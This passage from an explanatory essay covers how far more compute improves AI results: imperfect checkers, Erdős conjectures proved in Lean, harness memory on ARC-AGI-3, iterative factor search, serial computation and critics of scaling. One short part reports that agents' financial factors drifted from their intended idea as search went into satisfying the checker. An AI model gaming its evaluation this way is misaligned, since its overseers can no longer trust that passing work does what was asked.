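Here s is the chance that a candidate passes the check. The second factor is the chance that at least one of the N candidates passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are right. It doesn't depend on N, so it sets a ceiling that more sampling can't raise. In the example the ceiling is 0.99%, and 500 candidates are enough to reach more than 99% of that ceiling.

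The same calculation is simpler in odds. Passing the check multiplies the odds that a candidate is right by t/f, which is 100 in the example, so the odds improve from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. The checker provides about 6.6 bits of evidence, but reaching even odds takes 13.3. The rest must come from a better checker or a better prior. If one candidate in 100 were right to begin with, about half of the answers accepted by the same checker would be right.

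Using compute for more checks could also supply the missing bits. A second check whose mistakes were independent of the first's would multiply the odds by another 100, so about half of the accepted answers would be right, and a third check would raise that to 99%. But real checkers tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers in one set of maths problems fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges.

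Asking the same judges again can even make accepted answers less likely to be right. Suppose a majority vote over several calls raises the pass rate from 80% to 90% for right answers and from 30% to 40% for wrong ones. If half of the candidates are right, the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 73% to 69%. Iyengar proves that voting lowers the ceiling whenever it raises the pass rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the pass rate for right ones. Real judges met this condition on the maths problems but not on a set of hard science questions.

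Software tests are imperfect checkers too, since code can pass them and still contain a bug. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models write solutions to short programming problems until one passed the standard tests. They ran the accepted solutions through a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models' accepted solutions failed the hidden tests more often. Several of these models couldn't have matched, even with unlimited attempts, a single attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model at the time.

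The team also considered what happens when each accepted wrong answer does some harm. The best number of attempts was then often below ten, even if computing was free. Problems that take many attempts are usually hard, so a solution that finally passes is more likely to be wrong.

False rejections matter much less than false acceptances, because a checker that rejects some right answers but never accepts a wrong one only makes the search longer. Stroebl and colleagues give proof checkers as the main example, and these checkers are one reason mathematics suits large amounts of compute so well.

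### Open problems with a nearly perfect checker

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős is a set of 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or studied and that were still open in August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them from 652 unsolved problems, looking for ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. An AI system has to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, to solve it. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if every step follows.

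Without such a checker, marking proofs is slow. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes another project that sent 39 ordinary written proofs to a pool of thirty expert referees, two or three per proof. Lean removes that work but makes the solver do more. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an AI-generated solution to one famous Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on. A model can therefore find a correct argument but run out of budget before it finishes writing the proof in Lean.

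Each of five models got one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 solved none, and neither did Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch then made many further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets, and ended up with five solutions:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
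|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets like {1, 2, 4, 8}, in which every selection of numbers has a different total. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set must at least roughly double with each number added, but Astra found that it can grow more slowly than that.

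Repeated attempts suggest that Astra's lead of two solutions to none wasn't luck. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, each time for less than $300, whereas the other four models failed in all eight of theirs. If those models had had an even chance of success each time, the probability of eight failures would have been 1 in 256. Adamczewski and Bloom also think, after a first look, that the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three different arguments, so Astra wasn't just repeating one lucky idea.

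More spending on the same model helped much less. Epoch puts the cost of the benchmark run at roughly $20,000 and the cost of all attempts at over $220,000, so spending about eleven times as much raised the number of solutions from two to five. This comparison makes the extra spending look slightly less effective than it was. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software used an older model's lower prices. Most failed attempts in the first run actually used about $550 each, which would bring that run's cost to about $37,000. The run also solved problem 1, but Epoch didn't count that solution because it cost $405. On those figures, three solutions cost about $37,000, and five cost about six times as much.

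Another 56 conjectures remained unsolved after 172 attempts, or about three each. They may still have been solvable with more attempts, because a problem with a one in five chance of being solved per attempt goes unsolved after three attempts about half the time. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved by anyone, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. The count alone doesn't separate the effect of better models on this jump from that of bigger budgets.

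Costs that companies announce are hard to compare with Epoch's. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the tokens needed to find ten earlier results would cost roughly $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. That is about $200 per result, while Epoch spent about $44,000 per solved problem. The problems were different, and Sol's prices are about half of Astra's, but the main reason for the gap may be that Epoch's total includes every failure, while OpenAI's figure may cover only the attempts that worked.

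A better model probably helps here in large part because of what it has learned from past mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas in a new way, which is the kind of structure a model can learn in training. They also gave the models an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, but such a library had made no difference to accuracy in a similar benchmark. Knowing which idea to try therefore seems to matter far more than having access to the right paper.

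A reliable checker and plenty of past data don't guarantee equal progress in every field. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's index of mathematical ability. It scored 164 on the matching index for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167, even though programming also has automatic tests and a huge amount of past work.

### Keeping what the search has found

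Checking the digits of a combination lock one at a time makes the search short, but only if the searcher remembers the digits already found. Something similar happened on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, where the player has to discover each game's rules and goal by exploring. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people, so trying everything is a poor strategy.

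In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for the same model under two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information to a model and manages what it can remember. Under the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter also kept Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next and condensed the history when it got too long.

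| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

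Astra scored 34 points higher with its memory intact and reasoning set to "none" than it did at maximum effort under the Standard harness, and it cost less to run. When it solved the same game at the same effort level under both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

OpenAI had already found the likely reason while testing GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing that its model was better than its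 score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the same explanation.

Total compute is therefore a poor guide to a system's progress, because the system may make the same discovery hundreds of times. Even under the Standard harness, the most expensive runs weren't the best. Astra's score rose by 24 points between medium and maximum effort while the cost fell by nearly half, probably because a model that understands a game finishes it in fewer moves.

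The harness doesn't explain all of Astra's progress, though. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises a widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between their scores on that harness, 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, which is still a large improvement. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

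### Research that improves by small steps

Finance is a harder test of accumulated progress because the feedback is noisy. A factor is a formula that ranks shares by how well they are likely to do. In *From Search to Research*, Deng, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 ideas for factors from research reports on the Chinese stock market. In each round, an agent could write or revise its code, test it on prices from 2013 to mid-2024, and keep the best version. The researchers then scored that version on the following two years, which the agent never saw. The score covered risk-adjusted returns, how consistently the factor ranked shares, and whether it still expressed the original idea.

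All nine models did better after ten rounds than after three. Claude Opus 5 rose from 75.5 to 92.5, with most of the gain in rounds four to six. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached 83.4 after ten rounds for 3.25 yuan per task, beating Opus 5's three-round result, which cost 53 yuan.

More search could make up for a worse starting point, but the starting point depended heavily on the model. Eight of the models had a published rating of general ability, and ranking them by that rating gave exactly the same order as ranking them by risk-adjusted return after three rounds. The ratings correlated much less closely with how much each model gained over the next seven rounds (a rank correlation of 0.48).

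The researchers also had models take over each other's work after three rounds. The final score was 76.4 when Qwen3.7-Plus continued from GLM-5.3's work, and 72.3 when GLM-5.3 continued from Qwen's. Deng and colleagues emphasise the value of a good start, but the continuing model also matters a great deal, since GLM-5.3 reached 92.7 when it did all ten rounds itself.

Even here, some of the search went into satisfying the checker. For seven of the nine models, the factors drifted further from the idea they were supposed to express between the sixth and tenth rounds. An agent that keeps the best of many versions also selects partly for luck, so the final test on unseen prices is needed to show how much of its result is luck.

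Deng and colleagues expect search to help in other fields when the feedback is informative, the work carries over from one round to the next, small revisions are possible, and someone judges the final result independently. They think code optimisation meets these conditions, and that repeatable data analysis and scientific modelling may. They expect different patterns where the evaluation is ambiguous, feedback takes a long time or physical experiments are expensive.

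These conditions are reasonable, but the study tested only one field, where a computer gave the feedback in every round. It can't show how quickly the benefit disappears when a condition fails.

### Work that has to happen in order

In the same study, each of three models produced a better factor from five separate two-round searches than from one ten-round search. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, scored 89.8 with the separate searches and 83.4 with the single one. A lab with enough machines could also finish sooner by running the five searches at the same time.

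Some problems can't be divided into parts and worked on at the same time. In an easy Sudoku, a player can fill in many squares independently, so several people could share the work. In a hard one, each square may depend on the one before. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that many important problems in machine learning are like the hard Sudoku. For these problems, adding processors is not enough, and a system has to carry out more steps in sequence.

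Their formal definition uses circuits of simple logic gates. A problem with an input of length N is parallel if a circuit can solve it under two limits:

- The number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of N.
- The depth, which is the longest chain of gates that have to wait for one another, grows no faster than a fixed power of log N.

A problem is inherently serial if working on its parts at the same time can't speed it up much. Adding up a million numbers is parallel, because a computer can add all the pairs at once, then add the results in pairs, and finish after 20 rounds. Rule 110, by contrast, generates rows of cells that are each on or off, where each cell depends only on the three cells above it. These rules can imitate any computer program. Nobody knows a general shortcut to the millionth row, so a computer has to work out the rows in between.

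Liu and colleagues propose four kinds of inherently serial problem: systems of cells like this one, the motion of many interacting bodies, decisions that depend on earlier decisions, and mathematical questions. They include moving bodies because colliding billiard balls can also imitate a computer. In a mathematical question, each quantity may depend on the ones already calculated, but an ordinary school problem has only a few steps, so the theory matters mainly for much longer chains of steps.

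A calculation of 10^15 steps takes about 12 days on one machine running a billion steps a second. A million such machines can finish it in about a second if the steps are independent, but they still take 12 days if every step needs the result of the one before.

Most real work is a mixture, and Amdahl's law gives the limit. If a share s of the work must happen in order and n machines divide the rest, then:

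speed-up = 1/(s + (1 − s)/n)

If 10% of the work can't be split across machines, a hundred machines finish the whole job about nine times faster than one machine would, and a million finish it just under ten times faster.

A transformer takes more steps in sequence when it writes out its reasoning. In training, a model with 96 layers processes a whole passage in 96 sequential steps, however long the passage is. When the same model writes 32,768 tokens one at a time, it takes more than 3 million sequential steps, and each token can build on those before it.

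Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which one long chain of reasoning beat a majority vote over several shorter ones, using the same number of tokens. This is weak evidence for the hypothesis, since majority voting is also a poor way to pick the right answer. A test on simulated robots provides more direct evidence. In the most complex task, a network with eight narrow layers did better than one with four layers that were 16 times as wide.

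The theory assumes that some problems with fast step-by-step solutions have no fast parallel ones, which most experts believe but nobody has proved. It also concerns the worst case, so typical examples of a serial problem may still have shortcuts. An approximate answer may also be good enough. For problems that need an exponential amount of calculation, the quantity of work matters more than whether it must be done in sequence.

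A system can also replace sequential computation with a larger amount of parallel computation by guessing all the intermediate results at once and then checking every step in parallel. The number of guesses normally grows exponentially with the number of steps, but a good prior over the intermediate results would reduce it, as in any other search.

### Waiting for experiments

In cancer research, the slow steps take place outside the computer. In a Bloomberg column that News India Times republished, Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, contrasts it with coding and mathematics, where feedback is fast and answers are clearly right or wrong. A cancer treatment must be tested on living systems, which can take years to respond. He accepts that greater intelligence might improve researchers' hit rate but argues that it can't remove the wait.

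Suppose one candidate treatment in 100 works, each test takes two years, and a laboratory can test ten candidates at a time. Each round of tests then has a 9.6% chance of including at least one success, so finding a treatment takes about 21 years on average. If a better model helped the laboratory choose candidates so that one in ten worked, the average would fall to about three years. Even if every candidate worked, confirming the first one would still take two years.

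Compute can therefore save a lot of time in slow fields if it produces a better prior. Avoiding an experiment also saves far more than avoiding a failed attempt in programming, which costs a few cents. But the data behind that prior come largely from earlier experiments, which were just as slow.

Mukunda is sceptical of Dario Amodei's prediction that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if the work AI can't accelerate takes at most a tenth of the current time. If waiting for experiments takes half of it, faster thinking alone can at most double the pace. To reach tenfold, AI would have to make many experiments unnecessary or find quicker substitutes.

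Amodei himself recognises this kind of limit. Mukunda cites his remark that particle physicists have plenty of theories but lack the accelerator data to choose between them, and that it isn't clear superintelligence would change this. Likewise, the learner in the committee example had four rules that fitted the records equally well and needed to see another vote.

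## What do researchers who think scaling will fall short say is missing?

Language models learn mainly from what people have written, and several leading researchers think this leaves out something that more compute can't supply. Richard Sutton thinks the missing part is learning from experience. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks it is the ability to generalise, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks it is a model of the physical world.

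In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Most respondents worked at universities and all had chosen to take part, so the figure may not hold for the people who train the largest models. The question was also about current approaches, so someone could answer "unlikely" and still accept the bitter lesson.

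### Sutton and learning from experience

Sutton's argument in his 2025 interview with Patel runs roughly as follows:

1. A system can learn what to do only if it has a goal, because without one no action is better than another.
2. A language model learns to imitate what people say. Nothing in a conversation shows it whether it said the right thing, and it doesn't change when something unexpected happens.
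3. Methods that start from human knowledge have always lost in the end to methods that scale better.
4. So systems that learn from their own experience will eventually replace language models.

The third step is to use the bitter lesson against language models, which people usually cite as its best example. Sutton grants that they use massive computation, but he also calls them "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge" and expects them to reach the limits of internet data.

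Patel replied that imitation supplies a prior. A model trained on text about how people solve problems gets some answers right, and developers can then train it on the results of its own attempts. When Patel asked whether he agreed, Sutton said "No". In his view, prior knowledge is an initial belief about what is true, and a system without a goal has no truth to form beliefs about.

This objection is weak for models trained with reinforcement learning, because a checker determines whether their answers are right. The AIME results show that pretraining, whatever its purpose, makes right answers far more likely. Sutton did accept that maths is different, because a system can work out the consequences of rules it already knows, whereas in the physical world it has to learn what its actions will do.

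His historical argument is stronger. He agrees that starting from human knowledge needn't be bad in principle, but says researchers get locked into it. Go supports this, since AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo without using human games. But starting from human knowledge is much harder to give up in mathematics, because random attempts at a theorem all fail, while even random play in Go produces a winner.

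In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that imitation learning and reinforcement learning differ less than Sutton thinks, describing imitation as reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. He also compared human text to fossil fuels, which aren't renewable but didn't lead civilisation to a dead end. Patel expects language models to reach general intelligence first and then build successors that work the way Sutton wants.

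The two also disagreed about how much children learn by imitation. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on seal hunting in the Arctic, which takes too many steps for anyone to reason them all out, so young hunters have to copy their elders. Sutton accepted the example but called imitation a small addition to the trial and error that people share with squirrels.

### What Sutton is building

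Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. He takes a milder position in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview by Sequoia Capital. He now calls language models both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson, and estimates that skilled use of language makes up 20–25% of intelligence. He says there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge, and expects that people will copy a trained robot and let the copy keep learning instead of starting each one from scratch.

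A copied robot mind is a learned prior, so this amounts to conceding much of Patel's case. Javed narrows the dispute further. He doesn't object to pretraining, and says the big disagreement is that "we don't let them learn after that".

They want models to keep learning because of what they call the big world hypothesis, the idea that no learner can model the whole world because it contains many other agents, each about as complex as the learner. A learner therefore has to rely on rough approximations and keep adjusting them to whatever part of the world it is in. Sutton also calls synthetic data "a big mistake" because any program that generates it is tiny compared with the real world.

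The interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that newer self-driving companies have trained their cars largely in simulators. Javed answered that this takes a large team of engineers, who must correct the simulator whenever it fails to match the road, and that an agent should build and correct its own simulator. His account of the engineering work is fair, but the cars still learned to drive this way.

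The main obstacle to learning on the job is catastrophic forgetting. If a developer adjusts a whole network to fit one new example, the change damages what the network learned earlier. Developers can avoid this by waiting for a large batch of examples. The coding tool Cursor, for example, updates its autocomplete model from many users' data at once. But one user can't teach that model something specific this way.

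Sutton and Javed propose two changes. The first would give each weight its own step size, which sets how far one example can move that weight. The network would learn these step sizes as it trains, and most would be tiny, so old knowledge would survive. The second is continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps adding new units with random weights, because ordinary training gradually uses up the variety that the network started with. A *Nature* paper describes continual backprop, and Sutton hopes to combine the two methods well in the next couple of years. Javed doubts that anyone could add them to an existing model, because the network has to start learning how to learn at the beginning of training.

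### Sutskever and generalisation

Sutskever helped make scaling popular, which gives his doubts some weight. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview from November 2025, he called 2012–2020 an age of research and 2020–2025 an age of scaling, and said it is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

His main premise is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and his second is that more of the same training won't fix this. He concludes that current methods will keep improving for a while and then "peter out", and he doesn't believe that 100 times the scale would transform everything.

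One of Sutskever's examples is a model that fixes a bug by introducing another, then fixes that one by bringing back the first. To explain why the same models do very well on hard tests, he imagines two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first, partly because developers design reinforcement learning tasks with the tests in mind.

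The usual reply is that training does transfer. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) is written as a debate between an invented believer and sceptic, and the believer points out that training a model on code makes it reason better in ordinary language. Both sides can be right, because Sutskever's claim is about how much training transfers in models compared with people, and neither the example of the students nor the one about code measures that.

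Sutskever also thinks that reinforcement learning wastes effort when it grades only the finished solution. People have a sense of how well things are going along the way, which the field calls a value function. He suggested that emotions may play this role, citing a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and could still solve puzzles but took hours to choose his socks. A value function would give a system similar feedback before it finishes a solution. But he said that it only makes learning faster, and that anything a system can do with a value function it can also do without one.

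### How much of a driver's skill is prior?

Learning to drive is the standard example of how efficiently humans learn. Sutskever repeated LeCun's figure of ten hours of practice. In *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, the writer had to log 50 supervised hours in Florida. By contrast, Waymo's self-driving system has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation.

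At 30 miles an hour, a teenager's 50 hours of driving practice cover 1,500 miles, and Waymo's cars have driven about 130,000 times as far. But a 16-year-old has also spent some 93,000 waking hours learning to see, move and guess what other people will do. At the same speed, Waymo's real miles amount to 6.7 million hours, about 70 times the teenager's total. The comparison is rough, since it leaves out Waymo's simulated miles and Waymo may not have needed every real one. Still, most of the apparent gap comes from counting only the teenager's driving practice and ignoring the prior they had learned before it.

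Evolution may explain part of the remaining factor of 70 or more. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. He thinks that at age five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, although he had spent most of his time at home.

He doesn't think evolution prepared us to learn maths and programming, because both are far too recent. If people learn these quickly too, he argues, they probably have "better machine learning, period" rather than a complicated prior.

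The size of the human genome supports him to some extent. The genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or 6 billion bits, and it has to describe the whole body. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights stores over 2,000 times as much, so whatever evolution gave us must be compact.

But a better learning method also amounts to a better prior. As the committee example showed, learners with the same data and enough compute can differ only in which of the rules that fit they favour. If people generalise better from the same examples, they have a better-suited prior in this sense, even if it contains no facts about maths. In these terms, Sutskever is claiming that the prior is short and general, so researchers could discover it and write it down. He says he has ideas about it that he can't discuss. He also allows that neurons may do more computation than we think, in which case part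 of the human advantage would come from compute.

Patel's believer also counters the idea that people have a special ingredient by citing the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who found that a human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. This suggests that evolution made people cleverer largely by scaling up an existing design. But rodent brains gain far fewer neurons than primate brains do as they get larger, so the design mattered too, much as the transformer did for language models.

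### Can a model learn how to learn?

Gwern Branwen argues that scale will solve the problem of efficiency. A network that trains on enough different tasks can't store a separate trick for each, so it does better by learning how to pick up a new task from a few examples. On this view, the enormous training run corresponds to evolution, and we should compare a person's ten hours of practice with what the finished model learns from its prompt.

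GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games are the best recent evidence for this. With its memory intact, it learned the rules of small, unfamiliar worlds in about as few actions as people do, though it used thousands of dollars of compute.

The same results show the limit of this kind of learning, since Astra did much worse when it could keep only its own notes. A model can use a book in its prompt at once, but its weights stay the same, so it loses what it learned unless something preserves the text for the next conversation. Patel's sceptic says that a child who hears Copernicus's idea that the planets go round the sun sees the night sky differently from then on, whereas a network must be trained on an idea many times before it absorbs it.

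Branwen's argument therefore seems right for tasks that fit in a prompt and last a few hours. But games with fixed rules can't show whether a model could learn a job over several months. Sutskever uses "superintelligence" to mean a model that can learn this way, something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows very little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

### LeCun and the physical world

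Transformer quotes LeCun as saying, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." The argument is that acting intelligently requires predicting what each possible action would cause, and learning to predict text teaches a different skill, which is predicting which words follow which. On this view, a larger language model still won't have what it needs to plan in the world.

Yann LeCun proposes an architecture called JEPA (Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture), which predicts a compressed summary of what comes next instead of every word or pixel. A system that predicts video of a street pixel by pixel has to guess how each leaf will move, while a JEPA system could ignore the leaves and keep the fact that a car is slowing down. A second system would act, learn from the consequences and use the predictions to test a plan before trying it.

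Meta has published results for its version of this approach, V-JEPA 2, in which a robot moved specific objects on command without having seen them before. This is real generalisation, but over short and specific tasks. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, wants to extend the approach to abstract goals such as launching a product.

One reply is that language models do learn a model of whatever produces the text. Patel describes an experiment in which researchers trained a transformer on transcripts of the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board, and found that they could read the state of the board from inside the network. Sutton answered arguments like this by saying that people have a model of the world, but language models imitate people and so predict only what a person would say. The Othello result counts against this as a general claim, because the network had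 learned about the board itself. But an Othello transcript records every move, and no text describes a street that completely, so LeCun's case is much stronger for robots than for mathematics or software.

### Skills that nobody has written down

Another objection is that models need examples or practice to acquire a skill, and for many valuable skills neither exists in a form they can use. This objection doesn't depend on any theory of the mind. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports the argument from Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Running a huge computing cluster or making advanced chips depends on knowledge that stays in people's heads. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and described what they were doing, developers would need months of recordings to begin, and their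 first attempt to use the recordings would fail.

Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought is more optimistic. He expects AI systems that can do AI research to find an efficient learning method fairly quickly, because human learning shows that one is possible. Such a method would need little human data for each new field. Reed replies that automated researchers will probably be worst at inventing a new paradigm.

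Davidson is right that a better method exists, but that doesn't show how long the search for it will take.

Developers spend billions of dollars a year buying the data from outside suppliers, compared with tens of billions on compute. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds reinforcement learning tasks for several of them, told Transformer that human expertise is the bottleneck. Tasks that teach a model to resist attacks need top specialists in attacking models, whose supply is limited. This supports Javed's point that people still decide what a model practises on.

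### Most of the critics want big computers too

Most of these researchers still use large amounts of compute. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), had raised $3 billion when he spoke to Patel. He argued that SSI was closer to its larger rivals in research compute than its funding suggested, because they use much of their compute to serve customers. He also pointed out that AlexNet, the 2012 vision network he worked on, used two GPUs, and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel answered that people adopted the transformer only after it had worked at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed.

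Nvidia invested $5 billion in SSI in July 2026 and promised the company access to its Vera Rubin computing platform, according to Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA*. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 new research companies that had together raised $23 billion in two years. Fewer than 35% had a commercial product, and only slightly more than half had published any code.

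SSI published no research in its first two years, according to *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心. In August 2026 an investor whose firm backs SSI said he had tried an unnamed new model that would be the year's most important release. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported similar expectations. Outsiders cannot judge Sutskever's ideas about generalisation until the company publishes something.

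Oak Lab is the exception on compute. It aims to build a mind with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Javed admits that this is impossible with current technology. Sutton reasons that if energy efficiency doubles every 18 months, it will improve a hundredfold in ten years, so the right algorithm would only need to run on 2,000 watts today. He is still counting on computation getting cheaper, as he did in *The Bitter Lesson*.

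### How the predictions have turned out

Some sceptical predictions have failed. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave examples of ChatGPT's lack of common sense, and Patel notes that GPT-4 fixed them within a month. Patel's sceptic also estimated in 2023 that a model would need about 10^35 FLOP of training before it could write a convincing scientific paper. A computer doing 10^21 operations a second would take three million years to do this, yet by October 2026 OpenAI had released over 700 mathematical proofs by an AI system. The estimate assumed that developers would only enlarge the models of 2023, but they also added reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning. Its failure therefore supports new methods as much as scale.

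Progress in mathematics has since sped up further. thezvi's November 2026 newsletter, *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the formal proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that current methods have already stopped producing gains. It is less of a problem for Sutton, who a year earlier had treated mathematics as a separate case because its rules are known.

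Other criticisms still hold. The weights of the leading chatbots don't change as people use them, and self-driving cars still need far more practice than teenagers do. The largest claims remain untested because few came with dates. Sutskever didn't say when progress would peter out, only that he expects a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years. His remark about 100 times the scale is easier to check. If compute grows fivefold a year, by late 2028 developers will have 100 times as much as they had at the time of that interview, although their methods will also have changed.

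## What should a forecaster assume that more compute will buy?

Sutskever's doubt about 100 times the scale is a forecast of what more compute will achieve. To judge it, we need a prior, a starting belief about AI progress. We can base this prior on how much researchers have already tried, or on estimates of how much compute the goal requires and when developers will have it.

### Counting the attempts so far

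Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person hears how many researchers and how much compute the field uses, and whether it has produced artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. He asks how likely this person should think AGI is by the end of 2036.

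Davidson treats the research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. The classic formula for such cases, Laplace's rule of succession, gives the next trial a chance of 1/(n + 2) after n failures in a row. By 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI, so the chance for the next year was 1/66, and for the 16 years to 2036 it was 20%. But the same rule implies that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance of arriving in the first ten. Davidson therefore uses a more general rule:

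chance that the next trial succeeds = 1/(N + n/v)

Here 1/N is the chance of success that the forecaster gave the first trial, n is the number of failures so far, and v sets how quickly failures lower the estimate. If N is 100, 100 failures cut the chance to 1/200 when v is 1, but only to 1/110 when v is 10. Davidson prefers a v between 0.5 and 1. He puts N at about 300, with a range from 100 to 1,000, by comparing AGI with other ambitious technologies.

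When v is 1, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m/(N + n + m − 1). If each year counts as a trial, the chance of success by 2036 is 16/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1), or 4.2%.

If each year counts as one attempt, 2020, when OpenAI announced GPT-3, counts the same as 1970. Davidson's alternative is to count each 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run. We can compare the two counts by converting compute into ordinary years of research. By his figures, the total amount of research ever done in a typical field doubles about every 16.5 years. He estimates that one such doubling is worth about five doublings of compute, so each doubling of compute counts as about 3.3 ordinary years.

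From what a dollar could buy in 1956 to GPT-3, the largest run's compute doubled about 59 times. For 2036, Davidson assumed that compute would be 100 times cheaper and that the largest run would cost either $100 million or $100 billion. These assumptions give:

| What counts as a trial | Failures by 2020, in ordinary years | Trials from 2020 to 2036, in ordinary years | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
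| A calendar year | 64 | 16 | 4% |
| Growth in compute, to a $100 million run | about 190 | about 37 | 7% |
| Growth in compute, to a $100 billion run | about 190 | about 69 | 12% |

Counting by compute triples the number of past failures, which lowers the chance per ordinary year from 1 in 364 to about 1 in 490. But it also multiplies the number of trials before 2036 by two to four, which has the larger effect, so the overall chance by then rises.

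The result depends on how much a doubling of compute is worth. If a doubling of research is worth ten doublings of compute instead of five, the cheaper scenario gives 4.4%, hardly more than counting years gives. If it is worth only one doubling of compute, the same scenario gives 13%. So the forecaster has to assume how important compute is before using the method to estimate it.

When Davidson counts by compute, his headline estimate is higher, at 15%, partly because he gives half the weight to a later starting date. If serious attempts began only when developers could afford roughly as much computation as a human brain performs, there are few failures to count. He arrives at 8% by averaging the estimates based on years, researchers and compute.

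The isolated forecaster knows nothing about what AI systems can do, which Davidson lists as a weakness. He offers the result as a prior to update, and a forecaster in 2026 has a lot of evidence to update it with.

### Estimating how much compute the goal needs

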